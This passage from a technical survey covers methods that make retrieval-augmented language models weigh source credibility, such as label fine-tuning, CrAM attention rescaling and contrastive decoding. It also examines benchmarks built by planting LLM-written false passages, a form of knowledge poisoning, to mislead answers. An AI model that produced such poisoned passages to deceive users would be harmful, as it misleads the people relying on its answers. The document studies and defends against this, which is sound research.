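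Models can also underweight a source's stated reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted their answers toward a predictor's even when the prompt gave the predictor a 0% chance of being right.

### Data and label schemes

Fine-tuning takes more work than adding labels to a prompt. Pan and colleagues needed thousands of explanations from GPT-3.5 and three passes through the data for each model. Switching to a newer base model requires repeating the training.

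The training may also work only with the labels it used. CAG learned the words "high", "medium" and "low", and Pan and colleagues tested scores from 0 to 9 only on models without CAG training, so it is unclear how CAG-7B would handle a numeric score or the name of an outlet. Su and colleagues provide some evidence on transfer between labelling schemes. When they replaced every label with "unknown", their 4-billion-parameter model trained with exchanged labels also changed fewer verdicts, by 1.35 percentage points. When they lowered the high and medium labels by one level, the reduction was 0.57 points and not statistically significant. A developer who expects the labels to change could include several schemes in the training data, much as Hong and colleagues had to include both kinds of altered passage.

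## Changing attention and decoding according to credibility

Fine-tuning permanently changes a model's weights and may make the model dependent on the labels used in training. Two other approaches leave the weights unchanged and alter the calculation while the model generates its answer. One reduces the model's attention to passages with low credibility scores, and the other adjusts next-word probabilities. Neither relies on the model to interpret a label such as "low credibility".

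### How attention works

A language model splits its prompt into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every token take in information from earlier tokens. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query q with its own key and the key k of each earlier token, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

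attention weights = softmax( q · k / √d )

Here d is the length of the lists. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total to get the weights. The token then receives the weighted average of the values. If most of the weight for the last token before the answer is on the words "completely safe" in the forum post on ibuprofen, the answer will probably repeat them.

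An attention head is one such calculation, with its own way of producing queries, keys and values. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, and Llama3-8B has 1,024 in total. Heads specialize to some degree, so one may link a pronoun to a name while another picks out text that answers the question. The words of a false passage can affect the rest of the text only through attention, so reducing the attention weights on that passage directly limits its influence.

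### Rescaling the weights in CrAM

Deng and colleagues call their method credibility-aware attention modification (CrAM). It needs a credibility score for each passage and changes selected attention heads in three steps.

1. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, using s̄ = (s − min) / (max − min). Every token in a passage gets that passage's value. Tokens outside the passages, such as those in the question, get 1.
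2. It multiplies each attention weight by the value of the token that the weight refers to.
3. It divides the results by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

The table shows the calculation for five passages that start with equal attention. For simplicity, it leaves out the tokens of the question.

| Credibility score | Rescaled | Attention before | After multiplying | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
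| 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last passage gets no attention in these heads, even though it scored a respectable 6 out of 10, because the rescaling depends only on how the passages compare with one another. With two passages, scores of 8 and 7 have the same effect as scores of 10 and 1. If all the passages are poor, the best one still keeps its full weight. If all the scores are equal, the published formula divides zero by zero, so a developer has to add a rule, such as leaving the attention unchanged.

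The question and the instructions also gain attention, because their tokens keep a value of 1. If they had half of the attention in this example, their share would rise to 65%, while the best passage's would rise from 10% to 13%. CrAM therefore shifts attention from worse passages to better ones, and also from the passages as a group to the question and instructions.

### Choosing the heads

Deng and colleagues expected some attention heads to matter more than others in passing on false information. To find these heads, they adapted causal tracing, which disturbs one part of a model at a time and measures how the probability of a given answer changes.

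They start with a question, several sound passages, one false passage and the wrong answer that it supports. First they record the probability P₀ that the model gives to the wrong answer. Then they set the false passage's value to 0 in a single head, leave everything else unchanged and record the new probability P₁. The head's effect is

effect = P₀ − P₁

If changing an attention head lowers the wrong answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.37, the head has an effect of 0.03. The heads are ranked by their average effect over 100 questions, and another 100 questions are used to decide how many of the top-ranked heads to change.

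Most effects are close to zero, and their distribution is roughly symmetrical. Some heads have a negative effect, meaning that hiding the false passage from them makes the wrong answer more likely. Accuracy changed little as the number of selected heads varied over a wide range, but it dropped sharply when almost none or almost all of the 1,024 heads were selected. Deng and colleagues tried selecting up to twice as many heads as had a positive effect, so CrAM probably changes hundreds of heads.

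The search takes less time than fine-tuning. On one A40 graphics processor, testing every head of Llama3-8B takes two minutes per question, and ten questions were enough for good results. Choosing the number of heads took another 23 minutes, for a total of 43 minutes. The method still requires someone to prepare questions with false passages and to repeat the search for each new model.

### The effect of one false passage

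Deng and colleagues tested CrAM on the same questions used to test prompt labels, again with four Wikipedia passages and one false passage. The table shows exact match (EM) scores under the strict rule.

| Questions and model | Four sound passages | One false passage added | CrAM, ideal scores | CrAM, estimated scores | Exclusion, estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6% | 10.5% | 29.1% | 23.1% | 21.6% |
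| Natural Questions, Llama2-13B | 28.9% | 11.9% | 33.6% | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Natural Questions, Llama3-8B | 33.1% | 16.0% | 36.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 52.9% | 52.1% | 49.5% |
| TriviaQA, Llama2-13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 59.9% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 57.7% |

Adding one false passage to four sound ones cut accuracy by roughly half or more in most cases. In five of the six cases, the model did worse than with no passages. Llama3-8B, for example, answered 55.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without passages and 36.8% with all five. CrAM with ideal scores raised accuracy to 64.4%, slightly above the result without the false passage.

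With estimated scores, it is fairer to compare CrAM with excluding passages that score below a threshold. CrAM did better in all six cases, but only by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points, and on 1,000 questions the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. A plausible advantage of CrAM is that a sound passage with a middling score keeps some influence, whereas a threshold either keeps the passage or removes it. The size of the gain also depends on where the threshold is set.

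Deng and colleagues also increased the number of false passages from one to three, all supporting the same wrong answer. CrAM remained more accurate than the other methods, and its accuracy fell much less.

### Correct answers inside false passages

In four of the six cases, CrAM with ideal scores did better with the false passage than ordinary RAG did without it. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the false passages, which mention the correct answers in order to deny them. With those answers hidden, CrAM exceeded ordinary RAG's result for four sound passages in only two cases, by at most one point.

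This also affects the evidence for choosing heads. The next table compares CrAM as designed with a version that changes every head. All columns except the first include one false passage and use ideal scores.

| Questions and model | Four sound passages only | Selected heads | All heads | Selected heads, correct answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6% | 29.1% | 27.2% | 25.9% |
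| Natural Questions, Llama2-13B | 28.9% | 33.6% | 29.5% | 29.9% |
| Natural Questions, Llama3-8B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| TriviaQA, Llama2-13B | 62.5% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 57.9% |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 64.4% | 51.5% | 63.7% |

Changing all the heads lowered every score. The loss was largest for Llama3-8B, at 14.5 points on Natural Questions and 12.9 on TriviaQA. Deng and colleagues conclude that selecting the influential heads is necessary.

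Another possible explanation is that ideal scores have much the same effect as deleting the false passage. They give it a value of 0, and if it gets no attention in any head, none of its information can reach the rest of the prompt. Accuracy should then be close to that in the first column. The difference was less than five points for Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-13B, but Llama3-8B remained 11 to 13 points below. This reasoning doesn't explain that gap, so the large loss may come from a side effect of the procedure in that model.

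For the other two models, changing only selected heads probably helped because the remaining heads could still attend to the correct answer in the false passage. These models scored 0.4 to 4.1 points higher when only selected heads were changed than when all heads were. With the correct answer hidden, changing only selected heads gave higher scores in two cases and lower scores in two. CrAM's small lead over exclusion may have the same cause, since deleting the false passage also deletes the correct answer in it. The results with hidden answers cover only ideal credibility scores, so they can't show whether this is the cause.

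### Comparisons with fine-tuning and prompt labels

Deng and colleagues compared CrAM with the model that Pan and colleagues had fine-tuned to use credibility labels. Both are based on Llama2-13B. CrAM had a higher F1 with one, two and three false passages. F1 here measures how closely an answer's words match the reference, so it penalizes the fine-tuned model's long answers. CrAM still did better in most cases under the looser matching rule.

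CrAM had an advantage in this comparison because Deng and colleagues chose its heads using questions from the same two datasets. The fine-tuned model was trained on other data, in which "low" marked irrelevant passages rather than false ones. The result shows that a model can use credibility scores well without further training, but not how it would compare with a model fine-tuned on false passages.

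CrAM's advantage over simpler methods did not hold in another group's tests. Jiang and colleagues tried CrAM with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several documents. With estimated scores, it beat ordinary RAG in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But writing the scores in the prompt gave a higher EM than CrAM in seven combinations, by 1.9 to 9.2 points, and the same EM in one.

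One reason may be that CrAM rescales the scores so that the lowest-scoring of each question's 10 or 20 documents always gets a value of 0. If that document contains a needed fact, the model may be unable to complete the answer. This can't be the whole reason, because prompt labels also did better in six of the nine cases with ideal scores, where every sound document has a value of 1. CrAM's results also depend on which heads it changes, and researchers usually tune a competing method less carefully than their own.

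Both Deng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested only models with at most 13 billion parameters, none of which reasons at length before answering. Long reasoning could weaken CrAM. The formula gives tokens outside the passages a value of 1, so if a model copies a false claim into its reasoning, later tokens could attend to that copy at full strength.

### Blocking attention between passages

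A false passage can also influence an answer indirectly, because tokens in later passages draw on the passages before them.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes blocking all attention between retrieved documents, so that each is processed independently of the others. Each document's tokens can still attend to the instructions and to other tokens in the same document. This method needs no credibility scores, but the answer can still draw on every document, so a false one can influence it directly. The attention variant of *CrEst* addresses this direct influence instead, by reweighting documents according to scores estimated from their similarity.

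### When every source is poor

Relative weights have a more basic limit, which Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, demonstrate with a different kind of source. In their system, a central model reads the answers of six other models, its advisors. The system keeps a record of which answers turned out to be correct, and uses it to estimate the probability p that each advisor is right about the current question. Before softmax, it adds the following term to the comparison for every token in that advisor's answer:

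β = γ ln( p / p_max )

Here p_max is the probability for the best advisor, and γ sets the strength of the effect. Because softmax raises e to the power of each number, adding β multiplies the attention weight by (p / p_max)^γ before the weights are divided by their total. This reduces the weight of every advisor with a probability below p_max and leaves the best advisor's weight unchanged.

This avoids two of CrAM's problems. If all scores are equal, every source gets a factor of 1, so the formula remains defined. A lower score also reduces a source's weight only in proportion. With γ = 1, the scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 in the earlier example would turn equal attention into 0.24, 0.21, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.16. The last passage would keep most of its influence, which is reasonable for a score of 6 but might be too much for a false passage.

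Feng and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On a mixed set of difficult questions, Qwen3-14B answered 66.5% correctly on its own and 50.6% when all the advisors' answers were misleading and attention wasn't scaled. Scaling attention helped, but accuracy still fell below 66.5% once misleading answers dominated. Comparing the advisors with one another can't reveal when the model should ignore them all.

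The full system therefore estimates whether reading the advisors' answers will help at all:

expected accuracy = T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

T is the reliability of the best advisor, ρ is the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, κ is its accuracy alone, and δ is the amount by which bad advice lowers κ. Suppose ρ is 0.9, κ is 0.6 and δ is 0.2. With T = 0.5, the expected accuracy with advice is 0.65, so the system uses the advice. With T = 0.3, it is 0.55, which is less than 0.6, so the model answers alone. The two options have equal expected accuracy at T = 0.4.

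With this choice, Qwen3-14B answered 68.6% of the questions correctly even when all the advice was meant to mislead. It used the advisors for 21% of the questions, compared with 90% when none of the answers had been replaced. Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern.

A RAG system could use a similar rule to ignore poor passages, but under harder conditions. The same six advisors answered every question, and their answers could be checked afterward. About 170 checked questions were enough for a clear improvement. A website, by contrast, may appear in search results only once, and nobody may ever check its claims.

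### Adjusting the next word

Decoding methods act at the end of the calculation, when the model has given each possible next token a number known as a logit. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. In contrastive decoding, the system runs the model under two conditions and exaggerates the difference between them. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives the formula

P = softmax( z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

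where z⁺ are the logits under the preferred condition, z⁻ are those under the other condition and α sets the strength. Suppose the next word in the ibuprofen answer can be "risky" or "safe". With the agency page in the prompt, their logits are 2.0 and 1.0, which gives "risky" a probability of 73%. With the forum post, they are 0.5 and 2.5. If the agency page is the preferred condition and α is 1, the new logits are 3.5 and −0.5, and the probability of "risky" rises to 98%.

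The result depends on which condition the system gives more weight to. Context-aware decoding, an established variant, gives more weight to the prompt with the retrieved passages than to the question alone. This helps when a model ignores good evidence, but it also increases the influence of a false passage. A credibility score could be used to favor some passages over others, which context-aware decoding does not do.

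Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, come close to this. They are not the group behind the truth-discovery survey. Their method starts from the logits for the full set of documents and adds a contrast between two single documents:

z = z(all documents) + ε ( z(best document) − z(worst document) )

At every token, the system ranks the documents by the sum of two values between 0 and 1. The first is the model's estimate of the probability that the document contains enough information to answer the question. The second is high when the document makes the model confident about the next token. The system sets ε to the difference between the highest and lowest sums, so a larger gap leads to a stronger correction.

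Neither value measures credibility. The forum post says that the combination is completely safe, so it contains enough information for an answer and could rank first. A credibility score could replace the first value with no other change to the formula, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

They tested the method on questions about invented company facts, which no model could know from training. Each question came with one correct document among misleading, outdated and irrelevant ones. With five documents, the method raised accuracy from 11.4% to 16.7% for Qwen3.5-2B and from 17.8% to 21.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. On four standard datasets, it gained at most 1.7 points over ordinary RAG. The benefit came from the first value. A false document can make a model very confident about the next word, and without the first value, the smaller model's accuracy on the company questions fell to 10.4%,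 lower than when the system picked the two documents at random.

Other decoding methods weigh the passages against the model's memory. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, run the model with the ordinary prompt, with an instruction to follow the retrieved context, and with no context. They combine the three sets of probabilities as

p(final) ∝ p(ordinary) × ( p(context) / p(memory) )^λ

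A positive λ moves the answer toward the context, and a negative one moves it toward the model's memory. The system intervenes only when the two disagree. The direction of the adjustment depends on the user's instruction and on which side is more confident, and its strength depends on a reliability estimate. For the context, this estimate mainly reflects whether the retrieved text supports the answer drawn from it. For memory, it reflects whether the model gives the same answer to three differently worded prompts. In some clear cases, the system skips this calculation and returns the remembered answer.

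When the models were instructed to seek the true answer, the method raised accuracy on three sets of misleading passages by 13 to 65 points across five models. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 10.0% to 75.4% on one set. Accuracy with sound passages fell by 0.6 to 7.2 points. In a test on Qwen2.5-14B, removing the reliability estimates lowered accuracy by about five points on both kinds of passage, so the estimates improved the balance between context and memory.

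These gains come from questions that the models could often answer without any documents. Qwen3-32B scored 84.6% from memory on the set where it gained most. The reliability estimate for the context would be high even for a well-written false article, because the article supports its own claim. The method can therefore protect what a model already knows, but it offers little help in choosing between two reports of something new.

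### Access to the model's internals

CrAM has to read and change attention weights while the model is running, which is possible with an open model on the developer's own hardware but not with a commercial model that accepts a prompt and returns text. The method also has to suit the model's design. Feng and colleagues apply their change only to layers that use full softmax attention, and some newer models also have other kinds of layers.

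Contrastive decoding leaves the attention heads unchanged, but it needs the logits for many possible tokens under several prompts and has to choose each token from the combined result, so it can't be used with a service that returns only finished text. It also takes more computation. Li and colleagues' method processes the full prompt and every document separately for each new token, so it needs six calculations per token with five documents and eleven with ten. CrAM processes one prompt and adds only a multiplication in the selected heads, so once the heads are known it takes little more computation than ordinary RAG.

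## How the benchmarks are built and what they measure

To test a credibility-aware method, researchers have to know which passages are false, but real search results rarely include that information. Most researchers therefore have a language model write the false passages. The meaning of a score depends on who or what wrote those passages, how many there are and how the researchers assigned the credibility labels.

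### The benchmark for credibility labels

Pan and colleagues' benchmark has 3,549 questions in seven datasets. More than three-quarters of the questions are in the five datasets without planted falsehoods: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, ASQA and RGB, which tests how well RAG systems cope with irrelevant text. The difficulty in these five is finding the useful passages. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten passages and each MuSiQue question with 20, but only two are useful in either case.

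EvolvingTempQA, with 321 questions, is the benchmark closest to an ordinary web search. Pan and colleagues searched Google for each question and kept three relevant articles and four that were off topic or out of date. They wrote the reference answers by hand, and at least one is doubtful. A question about a food recall asks for the product, but the listed answer is "Tyson Foods", the company. The matching rule would therefore mark the correct answer, "chicken nuggets", as wrong.

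The news quiz has 480 multiple-choice questions from the weekly quizzes of CNN and other outlets, starting in July 2023. Each question has one genuine article that supports the right option. To make a fake, Pan and colleagues picked a wrong option at random and had a language model turn it into a statement. GPT-3.5 or Qwen then wrote up the statement in the style of a news story or a tweet. The genuine article appears with one, two or three fakes, so fakes make up 50%, 67% or 75% of the passages.

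News questions suit RAG because the answers aren't in a model's training data, but this advantage disappears as newer models come out. For example, one quiz question is which Republican left the 2024 presidential race the previous weekend, and a fake article names Nikki Haley. Haley did leave the race in March 2024, so the training data of a later model may appear to support the fake article's claim.

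In the quiz, every generated article has low source reliability by definition, and every article from a reputable news site has high source reliability; nobody rated the articles for credibility.

The benchmark covers ambiguous questions, outdated articles and fake articles in separate datasets, but these problems can occur together in a web search. A system tested on one problem at a time doesn't have to identify which problems are present.

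### Wikipedia passages with added falsehoods

In their tests of CrAM, Deng and colleagues mixed four sound passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one to three false ones, so 20% to 43% of the passages were false. GPT-3.5 wrote the false passages as CNN news stories of under 200 words.

Deng and colleagues put the false passages directly into the prompt, not into the collection that the retriever searches. This gives every question the same number of false passages, whereas a search might return only false passages for one question and none for another. However, the test can't show whether better retrieval or reranking would have kept the false passages out.

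The ideal scores depend only on a passage's source, so an irrelevant or outdated Wikipedia passage gets a 10, just like one that answers the question.

Jiang and colleagues adapted this design for ReliableRAG. Each question comes with 10 or 20 Wikipedia passages, plus false passages written by GLM-4-Flash. A single false passage makes up 9% of the total when added to 10 Wikipedia passages and 5% when added to 20.

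With Mistral-7B and ideal scores, the SBS variant of ReliableRAG did slightly better on HotpotQA as the number of false documents increased, which suggests that the false passages contain useful information. Jiang and colleagues suggest that their method finds correct facts inside these documents. The test is therefore measuring something besides resistance to falsehood. The false passages in the CrAM tests also leaked correct answers.

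### Simulated sources

Hwang and colleagues needed sources with a track record, so they built them from single passages.

1. They found Wikipedia passages containing the correct answer to each question, and GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them into nine versions.
2. GPT-4o-mini invented nine wrong answers to the same question and wrote three passages for each.
3. For each question, a simulated source has a 60% chance of having relevant passages. This is its coverage.
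4. If it has some, its reliability p is the probability that it gets three of the true versions. Otherwise, it gets the three passages for one randomly chosen wrong answer.

Besides the tests with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, there is a series in which each reliability comes from a beta distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers between 0 and 1. The density of this one is

f(p) = 12 p² (1 − p)

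The sources' reliabilities are drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 31% of sources generated this way are wrong more often than right, and only 5% have a reliability above 0.9. For each dataset, Hwang and colleagues used 200 questions to estimate the reliabilities and 1,400 to test the answers, and averaged the results over ten random trials.

GPT-4o-mini wrote both the true and the false passages, so writing style should reveal less about which are false than it does in the CrAM tests. The sources are also more realistic, since reliable ones are sometimes wrong and unreliable ones are sometimes right. They are still simpler than real websites, because each source's reliability is the same on every subject.

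### Clean, misleading and mixed retrieval

A newer protocol, from Yigit-Sert's *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), leaves out credibility labels. It uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B first answered from memory, and then with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The true passages came from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones, with instructions to sound confident and use an academic or Wikipedia-like tone. The models were instructed to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, but were given no sources or scores for them.

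The main measure is the parametric override rate, which covers only questions that a model answered correctly from memory:

override rate = questions answered wrongly with passages / questions answered correctly from memory

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two true, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One true, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

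GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly from memory. With three true passages it got 28 of these wrong, two-thirds as many as the 42 it got wrong with three false ones. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages, which an automatic search had selected, were noisy or incomplete.

The confidence ratings support this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. GPT-4o's average was 1.607 higher with three false passages than with three true ones. Since the highest rating is 2, the average with true passages was at most 0.39, so at least 17 of the 28 wrong answers were hedged. In many of them, GPT-4o may have written that the passages didn't settle the question. The override rate counts such answers as the same kind of failure as confidently repeated falsehoods.

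The protocol is useful because it includes a test with only true passages. Without that test, readers might have attributed all 42 errors to the false passages. But the sample is small, and adding one false passage made GPT-4o miss only three more questions.

### Labels that give away the answer

| Test | Writer of the false passages | Share that is false | Basis of the credibility scores |
|---|---|---|---|
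| News quiz, Pan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Qwen | 50% to 75% | Whether the article is genuine |
| CrAM, Deng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 20% to 43% | Whether the passage is from Wikipedia, or a rating by GPT-3.5 |
| ReliableRAG, Jiang and colleagues | GLM-4-Flash | 5% or 9% in the main tests | Whether the document is false, or a rating by GLM-4-Flash |
| RA-RAG, Hwang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Depends on the source | Agreement between sources |
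| Mixed retrieval, Yigit-Sert | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% to 100% | No scores |

In the news quiz, only the genuine article can be marked "high", so a model can find the right option by following that article and ignoring the rest. The labels also match the truth in the CrAM tests with ideal scores. A model can therefore score well on these tests by relying on the labels, even if it can't tell which of two unlabeled passages is false.

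Estimated scores reveal the answer less completely because they are sometimes wrong, but they may be more accurate in these experiments than they would be in practice. In the CrAM tests, GPT-3.5 both wrote the false passages and rated them. Its rating instructions gave two examples, a sensational report of "a groundbreaking discovery" that scores 0 and a plain encyclopedic statement that scores 10. The false passages in the test are news stories, and the accurate ones are encyclopedia text. GPT-3.5 could therefore have got many of the ratings right just by distinguishing news stories from encyclopedia text.

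Jiang and colleagues also used the same model, GLM-4-Flash, to write the falsehoods and rate the claims. This could bias the ratings either way, since a model might recognize its own style or find its own inventions plausible. A test with a different model in each role would help settle this, especially if it included true news stories and false encyclopedia articles. Yigit-Sert's false passages have the right tone for such a test.

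### Wikipedia and short answers

Apart from the two news datasets, these tests mostly take their sound passages from Wikipedia. Language models are also trained on Wikipedia, and the reference answers in Natural Questions come from it. The sound passages, the reference answers and the model's stored knowledge therefore often agree, which favors methods that check passages against that knowledge.

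Most of the questions ask for a name, a date or one of four options, and the false passages directly contradict that fact. Real pages can also mislead by omission. The scoring covers only the requested fact, so a model that gets it right receives full marks even if it repeats another false detail from the same passage. It gets no credit for warning the reader that the sources disagree.

A correct short answer also doesn't show which passages the model used. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, address this by removing, replacing or duplicating one passage and asking the question again. They have the model list the passages it used and state its confidence, and compare the two runs:

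divergence = 0.5 × change in passages used + 0.3 × change of answer + 0.2 × change in confidence

The change in passages is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If a model gives the same answer with the same confidence but cites entirely different passages, the divergence is 0.5, while an accuracy score would not change. On HotpotQA with Qwen-3 8B, removing or replacing a passage gave an average divergence of 0.61 to 0.63.

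Jain and Vedam didn't test credibility labels, and the passages a model lists may not be the ones that influenced its answer. Still, a researcher could use the same measure to see whether changing a label, instead of a passage, changes which passages the model cites.

### Separating judgment from obedience

A benchmark needs some true claims from weak sources and some false claims from strong ones to test whether a model evaluates evidence or just follows credibility labels. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one true and one false passage. The true passage has the better label in 80 questions, and the false passage has it in the other 20. A model that always follows the label scores 80% overall, the same as a model that ignores the label, judges the text and is right 80% of the time in both groups. Scoring the two groups separately would show the difference, because the first model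 gets all 20 questions in the second group wrong.

| Model | Better label on the true passage (80 questions) | Better label on the false passage (20 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Judges the text | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, so a benchmark can distinguish them only by reporting accuracy on each group of questions separately.

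The passages must also contain clues to their credibility, such as a figure that contradicts another in the same text, or a quotation from an original document that appears elsewhere in the prompt. Otherwise, a model could get the 20 difficult questions right only by luck or by already knowing the answers.

Hwang and colleagues' simulated sources come closest to this design. When the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, each good source has a 6% chance (0.6 × 0.1) of being wrong on a question, and each bad source has the same chance of being right. With nine sources, at least one of these exceptions occurs in about 43% of questions, or roughly 600 of the 1,400 in the test. Hwang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but they could score these questions separately without collecting new data. The result would show whether the vote can overrule a good source that is wrong, but not whether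 a language model can weigh a label against the text, since RA-RAG doesn't give the model the reliabilities.

The tests of CrAM and ReliableRAG use estimated credibility scores, so they produce similar cases by accident when the rating model scores a false passage above a sound one. Su and colleagues created such cases deliberately by swapping trust labels, but they measured how often the model changed its verdict. None of these studies reports separate accuracy figures for true claims from weak sources and false claims from strong ones.

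### Comparing gains between papers

Papers usually report a method's gain over ordinary RAG in percentage points, but the possible gain depends on how much the false passages lowered ordinary RAG's score. The table shows this for Llama3-8B, using exact match scores from Deng and colleagues for the first two datasets and from Jiang and colleagues for the others.

| Questions | Sound passages | Score without false passages | Score with one false passage | Loss in points |
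|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4 | 33.1% | 16.0% | 17.1 |
| TriviaQA | 4 | 64.3% | 36.8% | 27.5 |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 49.9% | 19.3% | 30.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10 | 23.5% | 12.5% | 11.0 |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 18.9% | 3.3% | 15.6 |

A single false passage lowers the same model's score by 11 to 31 points, depending on the benchmark. A 15-point gain therefore recovers nearly 90% of the loss on Natural Questions but only about half on HotpotQA. Dividing the gain by the loss makes results somewhat easier to compare, if a paper also reports the score without false passages.

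The number of sound passages poorly predicts how much a false one lowers the score. On MuSiQue, one false passage among 21 cut the score by more than four-fifths, probably because the false passage gives a complete answer, while the true answer has to be pieced together from several passages.

Even the divided figure depends on whether the false passages agree with one another. In the CrAM tests, they all support the same wrong answer, as they might in a coordinated campaign. Hwang and colleagues' simulated unreliable sources seldom agree, so they are easy to outvote. A voting method tested on the simulated sources and an attention method tested on the CrAM passages are therefore solving different problems, and comparing their gains can't show which method is better.

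The answer format also affects scores, since guessing helps on multiple-choice questions but hardly at all on open ones. The matching rule can make an even bigger difference, as it probably did when Jiang and colleagues retested Pan and colleagues' model. Developers may also have trained or tuned their method on similar questions. Pan and colleagues trained their model on one part of HotpotQA and tested it on another, so it had training on this type of question that the ordinary models in the comparison may not have had.

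Scores from small test sets have more random error. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 questions, 4.5 points with the 480 in the news quiz and 10 points with Yigit-Sert's 100. Comparing two methods is usually more precise when both are tested on the same questions, which isn't the case when two papers use different samples.

Researchers set the share of false passages in these benchmarks, so a gain in a test doesn't translate directly into a gain in use. Suppose a method adds 20 points of accuracy on questions with a false passage among their search results, but loses 1 point on all others because it sometimes discounts a sound passage. It improves overall accuracy only if more than about 5% of questions have a false passage among their results. A developer would have to estimate that share from the system's own search results.

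## What happens when the scores are wrong

Credibility scores are sometimes wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. A rating list may be out of date, or a model may misjudge a passage on a subject that its training data barely covered. The damage depends on how often the scores are wrong, whether the errors lean in one direction, and how the system uses the scores.

### The cost of estimated scores

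Jiang and colleagues ran four methods with both ideal and estimated scores, on nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The table averages the nine results. The last column shows how much of each method's gain over ordinary RAG, which averaged 13.1%, disappeared with estimated scores.

| Method | Ideal scores | Estimated scores | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score written in the prompt | 31.9% | 24.6% | 39% |
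| Attention scaling (CrAM) | 29.1% | 20.4% | 54% |
| ReliableRAG, variant TBS | 43.0% | 30.3% | 42% |
| ReliableRAG, variant SBS | 42.6% | 24.6% | 61% |

Wrong scores hurt CrAM less in the original tests. On Natural Questions, replacing ideal scores with GPT-3.5's lowered its exact match (EM) from 33.6% to 25.1% with Llama2-13B and from 36.9% to 30.7% with Llama3-8B. These drops are 39% and 30% of the gain from CrAM. On TriviaQA, the three models lost 3% to 12% of the gain. With Llama3-8B, labels in the prompt lost a larger share of their gain than CrAM did on both datasets, which is the opposite of the order in the table.

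The type of question probably explains the reversal. Most questions in the CrAM tests ask for one fact, which may appear in several of the four Wikipedia passages. Wrongly suppressing one passage therefore does less harm than it does for the multi-step questions in the table.

The difference between Natural Questions and TriviaQA may come from the scorer. Deng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to rate passages using its own knowledge. All three of their models answered far more questions from memory on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, and GPT-3.5 probably also knew more of the TriviaQA answers. If so, its ratings are worst where the system most needs the retrieved passages. But the models' own knowledge of trivia could instead have made up for bad ratings, and a single accuracy figure for the scorer can't distinguish the two explanations.

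A better rating model recovers much of the loss. Jiang and colleagues tried three rating models in a simplified version of TBS that selects 20 triples in one step and builds no chains. The table compares their results with those of the same procedure using no credibility scores and using ideal ones.

| Scores from | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 29.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
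| GLM-4-Flash | 34.4% | 23.7% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4% | 27.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.3% | 30.1% | 20.4% |
| Ideal scores | 47.5% | 30.8% | 22.8% |

GLM-4-Flash's scores closed about a quarter of the gap between using no scores and using ideal scores on two datasets, and none of it on the third. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's scores closed between 66% and 90% of the gap. Jiang and colleagues call the differences between the three rating models relatively small, but they are large compared with the gap. However, all the claims concerned facts from Wikipedia, which a larger model is more likely to remember, so the improvement may not carry over to recent news or private documents.

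### Random noise and systematic bias

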